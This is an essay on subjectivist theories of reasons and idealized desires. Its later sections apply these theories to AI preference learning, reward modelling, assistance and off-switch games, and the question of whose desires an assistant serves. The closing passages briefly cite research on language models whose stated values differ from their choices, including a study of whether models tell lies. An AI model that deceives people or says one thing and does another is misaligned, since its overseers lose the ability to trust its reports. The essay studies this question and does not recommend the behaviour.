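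Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that subjectivists have no good reason of their own to look past the desires people actually have. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out this challenge and tries to meet it. Suppose you want to know the time and your watch has a weak battery. It makes sense to change the battery because the time doesn't depend on your watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. If the time were whatever your watch showed, every reading would be right and a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Enoch thinks we naturally trust informed desires more than ignorant ones for the same reason, because we expect them to lead us to what is really valuable. Subjectivists can't say this, because on their view nothing is valuable independently of desires.

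Subjectivists could say that corrected desires give more believable results. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart even though the marriage would fail miserably, and few people would say that marrying him would be good for her because she wanted it. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but doesn't think it is enough. If a theory uses corrected desires only because they match what we already believed about the woman's good, it looks rigged. People ordinarily try to learn about a thing before they trust their desire for it, but he thinks this doesn't help subjectivists, since people probably do so because they assume its value is already there. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that people think this way and propose to revise it. The exception is large because, as Sobel points out, many prominent subjectivists have presented their views as revisions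 of this kind.

Sobel's main reply is that correction tracks what the option is like, which is independent of desire but is not a fact about the option's value. He compares correction to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. These precautions make sense without any view about which flavour she ought to like, because they give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then settles the matter.

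This reply depends on Sobel's claim that when someone wants a thing only because she has a mistaken picture of it, her desire is for the thing "as it is falsely imagined to be". The diner wanted freshly filled cannoli, and there weren't any. In an ordinary sense she did want the cannoli on the menu, which Sobel doesn't deny, but on learning about the packet she would naturally say that they weren't what she really wanted.

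The reply better explains why a subjectivist may discount a desire than why they may add one. Sobel's own example is a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Since she doesn't desire pineapple either as it is or as she imagines it, information can't show whether it is what she wanted. Sobel can say that pineapple would be good for her because she would want it if she had an accurate idea of it, but then its value depends on a desire she doesn't have.

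Hubin avoids this by counting only final desires that people actually have, and using the facts to work out what would satisfy them. The woman already wants to eat things she enjoys, and pineapple would be one of them. Enoch objects that Hubin, too, must explain why some desires count and others don't. This seems easier for Hubin, because satisfying an instrumental desire is pointless if what is desired won't serve the end. Hubin has more trouble with a boy who has never cared about music but would come to love it for its own sake. Hubin can say that the boy wants to enjoy himself, but this treats music as a means to enjoyment, which is not how the boy would come to care about it.

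Enoch also argues that subjectivists have a positive reason to stay with actual desires. They think that a person's good must engage her and not be alien to her, and he takes "her" to mean the person as she is now. Sobel answers that people are rarely alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Travellers, for example, ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires would not be one's own.

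Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, rejected Sobel's defence. *Normative Reasons* answers the original challenge partly by comparing reasons with colours. Even if a tomato is red only because of how it looks to us, we can still say that its colour is how it looks in daylight, not under a green lamp. So a property can depend on some of our responses without depending on all of them. But the choice of daylight may be partly a convention, and subjectivists need a better reason than convention for preferring informed desires. Sobel's account of what desires are for gives them one, at least when they want to discount a desire.

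In an essay later than the one with the petrol example, Williams's justification was that every rational deliberator already has a general interest in being correctly informed, but not necessarily in being prudent or moral. Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument for this, though Williams demands one from anyone who says that all rational people are committed to morality. Sobel adds that a universal wish to be informed would give everyone a reason to get information but would not make information part of sound deliberation. If all rational people wanted to look at great paintings, it would not follow that they deliberate soundly only when in front of them.

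### Removing errors or supplying everything

Philosophers who think desires need correcting disagree about how much. Williams requires no false beliefs, plus whatever a person could reach by deliberating. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick required much more. In his formula, a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. Many later accounts of well-being follow Sidgwick in requiring full information.

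Suppose a retired teacher is thinking of moving to a village in Portugal. Correcting her false beliefs might mean telling her that the house needs a new roof. Full information would also include what every winter would be like for her, both there and in each of the other places she could afford. It would catch mistakes that correcting false beliefs misses, since she may never have thought about the winters. But nobody could give her full information, and the idea may not even be coherent. Sobel once argued that a person could not have an accurate idea of all her possible first kisses, because after experiencing a few she could no longer experience another as someone who had never been kissed.

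Sobel's reply to Enoch doesn't require all this information, since a person can have an accurate idea of an option without knowing every truth. He points out that Williams and the American philosopher David Lewis asked for less than full information, and that Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination. But it isn't always clear which facts belong to an accurate idea of an option. If a woman vividly imagined what happens to each mouthful of her dinner after she swallowed it, she might lose her appetite. What she imagined would be true of the dinner, but her disgust hardly shows that she was wrong to want it.

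The philosopher Connie Rosati has suggested letting the person decide which conditions count. On her view, something is good for a person only if she would care about it for her actual self under the right conditions. Conditions are right only if she would care, when thinking as well as she normally can, about what she would want under them. The woman at dinner can therefore dismiss her disgust as irrelevant. Sobel thinks this improves on Williams's appeal to an interest in being informed, but he would rather keep the standard of sound deliberation independent of what a person wants. One difficulty for Rosati is that someone might give no weight to what she would want if she learned an unwelcome truth about her husband, and her refusal to consider it could be what needs correcting.

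Williams accepts that deliberation has no definite limit. It involves imagination, so he sees no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. Whether someone has a reason is therefore often vague, because it depends on how ambitious a process of deliberation we imagine leading him to it. Williams thinks a theory ought to preserve this vagueness, and that it is a problem only for those who want to accuse people of irrationality, since they need to say precisely what rationality requires.

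The idea of a mistake becomes less definite as correction goes further. If the teacher wants the house only because she thinks the roof doesn't leak, and it does, she has made a factual error. If she would lose interest after an afternoon of picturing January in the village, she has probably misjudged what she wants. If she would lose interest only after ten years of travel and a religious conversion, it is more natural to say that she would have become a different sort of person.

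### When correction removes the reason

The surprise party example showed that informing someone of a reason can destroy it. Shope (1978) identified the general mistake behind such cases and named it the conditional fallacy. We commit it when we define something by what would happen if a certain condition held, and overlook that the condition would change the thing we are defining.

Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, shows how a simple form of subjectivism makes the mistake. On this theory, a person has a reason to do something if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she were fully informed and fully rational. This wrongly implies that someone who needs to look up a fact has no reason to go to the library, because she would not need the library if she knew everything, just as the lost tourist would not need her map. The theory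 can also imply reasons that don't exist. Full information might give a person a refined palate and a passion for expensive wine, but he has no reason to buy it now if it tastes the same to him as cheap wine.

Correcting less does not by itself solve the problem. Robert Johnson, who pressed this objection against internal reasons in 1999, described a man who believes that he is James Bond. The man has a reason to see a psychiatrist. If we remove only that false belief, he no longer needs to go. The petrol drinker's case is easier because removing his false belief changes what he wants to do but leaves the petrol in the glass.

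The usual repair is to treat the corrected person as an adviser, as Sobel did with Nate. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, explains it with an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A woman loses badly at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. If she were fully rational, she would walk over and shake hands. On what Tubert calls the exemplar model, she should therefore do what her rational self would do. But if she does walk over, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting the other player. On the advisor model, her rational self takes this into account and wants her to leave the court and calm down. The same model sends the reader to the library and the man who thinks he is Bond to the psychiatrist. (Ideal-observer theories use a related device, but they ask what an impartial, fully informed spectator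 would approve of and so no longer rely on this particular person's desires.)

Johnson objects that the adviser model replaces motivation with advice. The calm squash player wants the angry one to leave, but neither of them has to want to leave. Tubert answers that the adviser must hold fixed the actual person's capacities and final desires, though not her instrumental ones. If she wants to take the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach, the adviser must hold fixed her desire to be at the beach, but not her desire to take that bus, since the adviser may know of a better way to get there. Any advice then appeals to some motive the actual person already has, even if she doesn't see the connection.

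Robertson defends Williams without changing the model. Williams's view requires only that the consideration could move the person after sound deliberation, and the reader can know that she is missing a fact, and go to the library for that reason, without knowing the fact itself. This reply works less well for the man who thinks he is Bond, because he can't recognise that belief as a delusion and still hold it. But he may be able to accept from a friend that something is wrong with him, much as Nate could accept that he would be glad he went into the living room.

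If the adviser has to respect final desires, correction has a limit. Tubert allows that a final desire may depend on a false belief. Someone might want a round square for its own sake because he thinks there could be one, and an adviser wouldn't tell him to look for it. But if a final desire doesn't depend on a false belief and the person would keep it after fully imagining what it involves, the Humean has nothing left to correct.

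### Ends that survive every correction

Hume's remark about the scratched finger is about desires of this kind. Almost anyone who chose the destruction of the world over a scratched finger would be making a mistake about means, since the finger and everything else he cares about would be destroyed too. Hume claims that if someone understands this and still prefers the destruction, his preference is not contrary to reason. He says the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

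Williams gives a more ordinary example of an end that deliberation doesn't change. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family of soldiers insist that he join the army, but he hates everything about military life. If his family say there is a reason for him to enlist, and would still say so after learning that nothing in his motivational set could lead him to it, they are claiming that the reason is external. Most readers will side with Owen, and the Humean can explain why, since a tradition that means nothing to him doesn't give him a reason just because it matters to his relatives.

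The same principle is harder to accept when applied to people who don't care about what they need. Williams thinks that someone could lack any interest in what he needs, and that if this lack doesn't come from a false belief and would survive deliberation, he has no internal reason to pursue what he needs. Williams stresses how strong these assumptions are and how rarely we would think we knew them to be true. When we tell a man who keeps denying any interest in his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that he must want to be well at some level. That desire would give him a reason by his own standards, but if he lacks it and no other desire of his is at stake, the Humean has to withdraw the claim.

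Allan Gibbard's example of the ideally coherent Caligula shows that a cruel end can remain after all errors are corrected. Gibbard's character, named after the Roman emperor, wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, takes effective means to his end, and overlooks no conflicting desires. Giving him more information wouldn't protect his victims, because he would use it to torture them more efficiently. Nor would requiring him to be consistent, since his preferences already fit into a single ranking.

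Some Kantians hope to show that such a person must be inconsistent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, credits Julia Markovits's *Moral Reason* with an exceptionally clear case that immoral action is incoherent, and tries to resist it. Roughly, Markovits argues that valuing our own ends commits us to valuing the people who set them, first ourselves and then, because we are not special, everybody else. Caligula could reply that he cares about his project but has never claimed that it matters because a rational being chose it. Unless valuing something requires that further claim, he can treat his victims as he does without contradicting himself. Street accepts that, on her view, an ideally coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people, but adds that no actual human being is likely to be like him.

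### Tuesdays and agony

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be his and that it will be just as bad as on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks his preference is plainly irrational, although it doesn't come from a theory about Tuesdays or any mistake of fact.

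Parfit's argument from agony, in *On What Matters*, turns this kind of case into an objection to all desire-based theories of reasons. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony.
2. A person could deliberate ideally and still have no present desire to avoid some future agony, or any other present desire that avoiding it would serve.
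3. If reasons depend only on the desires a person has now or would have after ideal deliberation, this person has no reason to avoid the agony.
4. So reasons do not depend only on such desires.

A subjectivist might object to the second premise by saying that agony is by definition something one desperately wants to stop. Street has argued that a sensation counts as pain partly because the creature who has it takes it as a reason to make it stop. But this establishes a desire during the agony, while Parfit's premise concerns desires beforehand. The man with the operation will hate the pain on Tuesday but doesn't care about it on Monday, so the later desire doesn't guarantee an earlier one. Replying that no real person is like this would not help, because Parfit thinks a theory of reasons should also give acceptable answers about imaginary people.

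In a 2011 paper on Parfit's case against subjectivism, Sobel rejects the restriction to present desires in the third premise. He proposes that if someone will have a reason to get something later, she has a reason now to help her later self get it. Suppose the operation would cause the man 50 units of pain on Tuesday or 5 on Wednesday. If we count only what he cares about on Monday, Tuesday's pain counts for nothing and he should choose Tuesday. If we also count what he will care about while the surgeon is operating, he should choose Wednesday by a wide margin. All his reasons still come from his desires. Much the same grounds gave the woman who fled the crowded station a reason to take the train. The proposal also fits Sobel's account of information, since someone in agony has as accurate an idea of it as almost anyone.

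This seems to be the best answer to Parfit's argument, but it faces an objection. Parfit also imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document now that will give the land away. Sobel's principle implies that the young man has some reason not to sign, because the conservative landowner he will become will want to keep the land, even though the young man despises that desire. Sobel can say that the young man's ideals give him a stronger reason to sign. Some subjectivists will still think that a person's reasons should not depend on desires he now repudiates, and they will need another reply to Parfit.

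Street prefers to question the first premise. In a 2009 paper defending indifference to future Tuesdays, she argues that we find the man irrational largely because we imagine him in too little detail. We picture someone like ourselves with one inexplicable gap in his concerns, who would soon be in conflict with himself. To make him coherent, we have to suppose that he feels no dread on Monday night, has no plans that need him fit on Tuesday, and is not troubled by knowing that he will soon curse his own decision. Street thinks we should be less confident that someone this strange is making a mistake. She is right that sparse descriptions make poor evidence. But many people will still think he has a reason to choose the milder operation after they fill in all the details. Street has to say that their conviction reflects their own values.

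Neither reply changes the verdict on Caligula. Sobel's principle gives weight to a person's own later desires, but Caligula's victims are other people, and a coherent Caligula will never wish he had spared them.

### The hope that everyone would agree

Smith hoped that correction would go far enough to deal with such people. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that he accepts most of what Williams says about deliberation but adds that rational people try to make their desires systematically justifiable. They look for more general desires that would support and unify their specific ones, much as a scientist looks for laws behind observations. Someone who dreads pain on only six days of the week could make his concerns more unified by dreading it on the seventh too. Smith thought that fully rational people would eventually converge on what to want in any given circumstances.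 He took claims about reasons to be claims about what they would all want, so on his view Caligula has a reason to stop.

Hills denies that making one's desires systematically justifiable is a necessary part of rational deliberation. Doing so probably would not lead people to agree, either. Caligula's desires are already more unified than most people's, since nearly everything he does serves one end. A kind but disorganised person, who is fond of her neighbours, cricket and old churches for unconnected reasons, would have to change her desires much more to unify them, and she might do it by caring about fewer things.

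Sobel argues that even if corrected desires converged, this would not support a desire-based view. According to Smith, the best explanation of such agreement would be that there are "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths". These truths would then be the source of our reasons, and corrected desires would only indicate what those reasons are. Sobel compares such desires to the groundhog whose behaviour supposedly forecasts six more weeks of winter, though nobody thinks it causes the cold. If corrected desires did not converge, Smith's definition would imply that nobody has any reasons. A Humean can avoid this result by letting reasons differ from person to person, but must then accept that Caligula's corrected desires give him reasons too.

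### Criticism that is not a charge of error

Williams thinks we can still tell such people that they are inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or that things would be much better if they had different motives. These criticisms can be true and worth making even if the person has no reason, in Williams's sense, to change. He remarks that an egoist's fault is not typically irrationality. Caligula is cruel because of what he does to people and why he does it, and being well informed and coherent does not make him less cruel.

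Williams objects to adding that the person is irrational because he ignores a reason that holds whatever his motives are. Anyone who says this has to explain what coming to see such a reason would involve. Owen must acquire the motive to enlist because he has deliberated correctly. A rousing speech from his family wouldn't be enough, because it might move him without his having got anything right. But deliberation has to start from some motive, and by hypothesis Owen has none that leads to the army. If he did, he would have had an internal reason all along. Williams concludes that the suggestion that the person is irrational is bluff once we have clearly set aside any appeal to his own motives.

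He also uses the Wingraves against philosophers who believe in external reasons. Most of these philosophers would presumably say that the family are wrong and Owen has no reason to enlist. They would then have to hold that the family either mean something special by their words or are claiming that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist. The family almost certainly mean nothing of the kind. They think Owen ought to care about the family's honour, and calling this a reason makes it sound as though he has reasoned badly.

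John McDowell replied to Williams that a person might come to see things correctly through something more like conversion than reasoning, and that what he then saw could already have been a reason for him before he saw it. Williams admitted that deliberation has no fixed boundary, so this is hard to rule out. But McDowell's reply succeeds only if there is a correct way of seeing Owen's situation that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the possibility of conversion doesn't by itself show which way anyone ought to convert. A Humean denies that there is such a way, so the dispute returns to whether value depends on desire.

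In his later essay on blame, Williams allows that telling someone he had a reason can do some good even when the claim is not yet true. Most people want the respect of people they respect. A man who hears that he had a reason to keep his promise may come to care about keeping promises because he cares what his friends think of him, and then he has the reason they said he had. This will not work on Caligula, who wants nobody's respect. People who care about his victims have their own reasons to stop him, and those reasons do not depend on whether he has made a mistake.

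## From expressed preferences to what people want

To correct someone's desires, we have to know what she wants and which of her beliefs are false. Developers usually know neither, because a rater's recorded choice looks the same whether she liked the answer, believed something false about it or clicked the wrong button.

A formula common in economics and machine learning keeps these possibilities apart:

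P(choose a) ∝ exp(β Σ b(s)u(a,s))

An option a is something the person could do, such as drinking what is in a glass, and s is a way the world might be, such as the glass holding petrol. She gives s the probability b(s), and u(a,s) is how much she wants what she will get if she chooses a and s is true. Multiplying the two for each s and adding up the results (Σ) gives the value she expects from a, as in the earlier comparison of the bus and the train. β measures how reliably she chooses the option from which she expects the most value. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it increases she comes closer to always choosing that option. The function exp turns each result into a positive number, and ∝ means we divide by the total for all the options, so that the probabilities of choosing each one add up to one.

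The reward model uses the two-option case of this formula, with β set to 1 and a single score in place of the sum. That one score has to represent both the rater's beliefs and the rater's desires.

Researchers also disagree about what β stands for. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat it as noise in choosing, so that someone who takes the option with the lower expected value has made a mistake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but that an observer cannot see everything they care about. On this second reading nobody has made a mistake, even though both readings fit the same choices.

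### Two drinkers and one bottle

Suppose a host offers Tom and Ruth a drink from Williams's bottle, which holds petrol. Tom wants gin and is fairly sure the bottle holds gin. Ruth dislikes gin, craves petrol, and is fairly sure the bottle holds petrol. The values below cover everything each of them cares about, including health, and not drinking is worth 0 to both.

| | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
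| Probability that the bottle holds gin | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of drinking gin | 5 | −7 |
| Value of drinking petrol | −25 | 3 |
| Expected value of drinking | 2 | 2 |

With β at 1, each of them drinks with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. Even if we repeated the offer a thousand times, we couldn't tell them apart by their choices as long as neither learned anything, although only Tom is making a factual error. A model fitted to their choices gives drinking a score of 2 for both, so an assistant that relied on this score would serve petrol to both. We also can't tell from their choices how much they want the drink, because someone who valued drinking at 4 and had a β of 0.5 would also drink about 88 per cent of the time.

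Other choices would separate them. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) sets out a general procedure, which we can apply to the bottle. We first let Tom and Ruth choose between a glass they know holds gin and one they know holds petrol, which shows what each wants. Then we offer them either the bottle or a lottery that gives gin with a stated probability and petrol otherwise. Tom prefers the bottle until the lottery's chance of gin passes 0.9, which shows that he thinks the bottle has a 0.9 chance of holding gin. Ruth switches at 0.1, so she thinks the chance is 0.1.

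This works only if they believe the stated odds, and ordinary preference data contain no such choices. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), choices under uncertainty do little to separate beliefs from desires at realistic sample sizes, because a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other. The paper presents this as a feature of its statistical estimates and does not claim that beliefs and desires are impossible to separate. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) traces the problem to work from the 1980s by Karni, Aumann, Savage and others.

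### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a stronger result, which holds even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, which contains all the person's rationality and biases, turns a reward function into behaviour. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if together they produce it.

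Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given some planner. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no desires. The practical risk is also large, because whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function for which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

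When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and find that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- An indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything. On this account Tom wants nothing, and would do the same whatever he wanted.
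- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. Tom then wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Now everything Tom does is a mistake.

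Describing any of these takes little more than describing the behaviour. No compatible pair can have a much shorter description than the behaviour does, because anyone who has the pair can work out the behaviour from it. Simplicity doesn't even settle whether a person wants a thing or wants to avoid it. If we reverse the sign of a sensible reward function and adjust the planner to match, we get an equally compatible pair of about the same length. In the choice formula, Tom's 88 per cent also fits a man for whom drinking is worth −2 and whose β is −1.

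The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair would have to specify the exact size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number in someone's head changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

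They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this with Hume's point that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison doesn't quite suit a Humean subjectivist, for whom Tom's desires are facts about Tom, but the result shows that an observer can't work out those facts from his behaviour alone.

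A Humean can defend some of the missing assumptions from what a desire is. To want something is partly to be disposed to do what one thinks will get it. So someone who always did the opposite would not have the desires that the anti-greedy account gives them, and someone whose desires had no effect on their actions would hardly have desires at all.

The greedy account is harder to dismiss. Tom would put his glass down if someone told him it contained petrol, so the account implies that he likes drinking petrol when he hasn't been told and dislikes it when he has. Maurice removed the cycle in his preferences by the same kind of redescription, and in both cases the reply is that we have to find out which differences the person cares about. Tom cares about what is in the glass, not whether he has been told. We can't prove that from his behaviour alone, but most of what we know about other people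 suggests it.

### Inferring desires from imperfect choices

Evans and colleagues had already built such assumptions into a working method. They describe a person by her desires, her beliefs, the noise in her choices, and how steeply she discounts the future. They start with a range of possible descriptions and calculate how probable each one is after observing a few of her choices.

Some of their simulated people discount hyperbolically, so a reward after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steep the discount is. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop. The method infers that she probably wanted the café more but didn't foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the café.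 She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. The method assigns a probability to each explanation.

In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. A model that only counted choices would infer that she prefers doughnuts, but this one gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54 per cent of them chose the café. The margin of error is seven points, so that figure is compatible with an even split. It also shows only that the model's inference resembles other people's, because the diner is imaginary and nobody can check what she wants. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison as a priority.

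The method also assumes that Alice really prefers what she wants before discounting. But she wanted the doughnut most when she reached the shop, so a subjectivist has to argue for that assumption, as with the woman who fled the crowded station.

These difficulties need not matter for prediction. Rawat and Rust report that Google inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. If a driver takes a longer route because he wrongly thinks a bridge is closed, a model that attributes to him a preference for long drives can still predict his route, but it goes wrong when someone uses it to decide what would be good for the driver.

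### Asking people

Researchers can also ask a rater about her beliefs instead of inferring them. These include her beliefs about what the system can do, which also affect her choices, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). But asking can alter the choice. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) considers experimenters who pay people for a decision and then for accurately reporting a belief. For some questions, no payment scheme can reward accurate reports without also giving people a reason to change their decision, because they may earn more by deciding with the later question in mind.

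People's reports may also differ from the beliefs they act on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test for this and applies it to language models. Suppose a hundred drinkers each say their bottle is equally likely to hold gin or petrol, but those who have gin drink far more often than those who have petrol. They must be relying on something they haven't reported, perhaps the smell. This conclusion holds whatever they want. But if their drinking didn't depend on what was in the bottle, they could still have misreported their beliefs.

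Even an accurate list of someone's false beliefs doesn't show what she would want without them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a rater has a preference about every pair of answers she might have seen, but the data record only her preference about the pair she saw. Her corrected desire is also unknown, because the data don't show which of those two answers she would have preferred if she had not believed a false sentence in one of them.

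We could ask her to imagine that the sentence is false, or show her that it is and let her choose again. People often guess badly about what they would want, so the second method usually gives better evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports earlier work by its authors in which students' preferences about their education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed when the researchers corrected those theories. But a change of preference might also come from wanting to please whoever made the correction. And for someone in Nate's position, either method could spoil the surprise.

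Developers could instead correct the belief for a random half of their raters. Suppose 70 per cent of the uncorrected raters choose answer A, but only 40 per cent of the corrected raters do. Ignoring sampling error, correcting everyone would turn at least 30 per cent of raters away from A. The comparison doesn't show which raters these are, so developers still wouldn't know which original choices were mistaken.

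An assistant that talks to one person can correct her directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether language models do so. A simulated user sends a paragraph that contains one false claim and makes no request. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) follows a narrower rule and intervenes only when a false belief gets in the way of what the person is doing. For example, when David looks for an apple in the wrong place, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This rule fits the Humean account better, since a false belief makes a choice mistaken only if the choice depends on it. To follow the rule, though, the robot has to know what David wants.

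People's past choices can predict their new choices slightly better than their own instructions do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They gave the choices to one copy of a language model and the instructions to another, then tested both on 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices matched 74 per cent of the person's own choices, and the copy with the instructions matched 71 per cent. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. When people had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one about half the time.

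The experiment measures how well an agent predicts people's choices, not whether those choices are mistaken. In a few of the pairs, one lottery was better than the other however much money one hoped to win. Someone who took the worse lottery had probably misread it, but an agent that predicted the same mistake in the new pairs would have scored a match. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) avoids this confusion by modelling a person's commitments separately from the process that turns them into recorded answers. Developers then have to decide whether to imitate the answers or learn the commitments.

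### Assistants with beliefs of their own

An assistance game models a human and a machine that both act to satisfy the human's desires. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which both players have the same reward function but only the human can observe what it rewards. Unlike a system trained against a finished reward model, the machine keeps learning about the human's desires from her actions, so it needs a model of how she chooses.

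The human in these games often knows more than the machine. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which she sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the literature also assumes both players know the machine's initial expectations. These assumptions suit someone who knows what she is ordering, but Tom doesn't know that the bottle contains petrol. If he asks for a glass from it and the machine assumes he knows what is in it, the machine will infer that he likes petrol.

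*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and a machine that want the same outcome but can observe different things. Suppose a robot shares Tom's desires but has smelled the bottle and puts the chance of gin at 0.01. Tom's expected value from drinking is 2, but on the robot's beliefs it is 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 25 = −24.7. They therefore disagree about whether Tom should drink, even though they have the same desires.

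Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, accept that such differences undermine their own guarantees about when a machine will defer to a human, and leave the problem to future work. They would rather have a machine learn the overall value a person puts on each act than split that value into beliefs and tastes, because the split relies on assumptions that real people may not satisfy. That is a fair reason for caution, but the overall value of the drink is 2 for both Tom and Ruth, and a machine that learned only that value couldn't tell which of them to warn.

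A helper's aims, as well as its beliefs, may differ from those of the person it helps. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that such a helper should draw the person's attention to true information and not alter any. Choosing what to highlight still gives the helper some influence, but Tom would have no complaint about a helper that showed him the real label.

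### The critique of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) criticises the "preferentist" approach, which treats people's preferences as basic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the approach's assumptions: preferences adequately represent human values, being rational means maximising preference satisfaction, and fitting AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

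*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the criticism. It argues that recorded choices mix what people value with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. A ranking of her preferences also omits her reasons. It can show that she puts honesty first, but not that she does so because honesty makes trust possible.

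A Humean can agree with all of this. A ranking omits, among other things, the difference between final and instrumental desires, and without it nobody can tell which of a person's desires depend on a false belief. So these points count against treating recorded choices as desires, but not against the view that value depends on desire.

Edelman and colleagues add that attempts to clean up preferences bring in outside judgments about human flourishing, for instance about what counts as full information. This is a serious problem for theories that require full information, but less so for corrected desire, because whether a bottle holds petrol and whether Tom would still want it if he knew are not questions about flourishing.

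They also want to describe the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as progress, though a ranking shows only that people's preferences changed. A Humean can point to the false beliefs slaveholders used to defend themselves. But if some slaveholders had no false beliefs and simply didn't care, the Humean has to condemn them on other grounds.

### Whose desires set the standard

Smart and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They also complain that researchers hardly address whose values are at issue. A Humean has to answer this question, because the same output can serve one person's desires and frustrate another's.

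The rater is an odd choice of standard. She may have no personal interest in the question and want mainly to follow her instructions and get paid, so her corrected desire might only be to mark the answer her employer would approve. The user usually has more at stake. For example, a user may want medical advice that will make her well, while the rater rewards advice for sounding reassuring, even if it won't help the user recover.

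The developer has desires too, and a system that serves those desires isn't failing the developer when it harms a user. Edelman and colleagues describe recommendation systems that keep people scrolling compulsively at the expense of their deeper goals. If the operator wants only revenue, such a system does what the operator wants. The public has no motivational set of its own. Its members' desires conflict, and any rule for combining them favours some people over others. A Humean can ask which rule a given person has reason to support, but can't say that one rule is correct regardless of what people want.

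The system itself might also have desires. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes how to look for them by asking a language model to choose repeatedly between two states of the world, varying the order of the options, and combining the answers into a network of preferences. But models' answers depend heavily on the method. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which the apparent consistency of a model's values varied with how researchers elicited them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two models' stated rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, GPT-4o scored −0.118 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.279. Newer models may be more consistent, but even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model wants anything.

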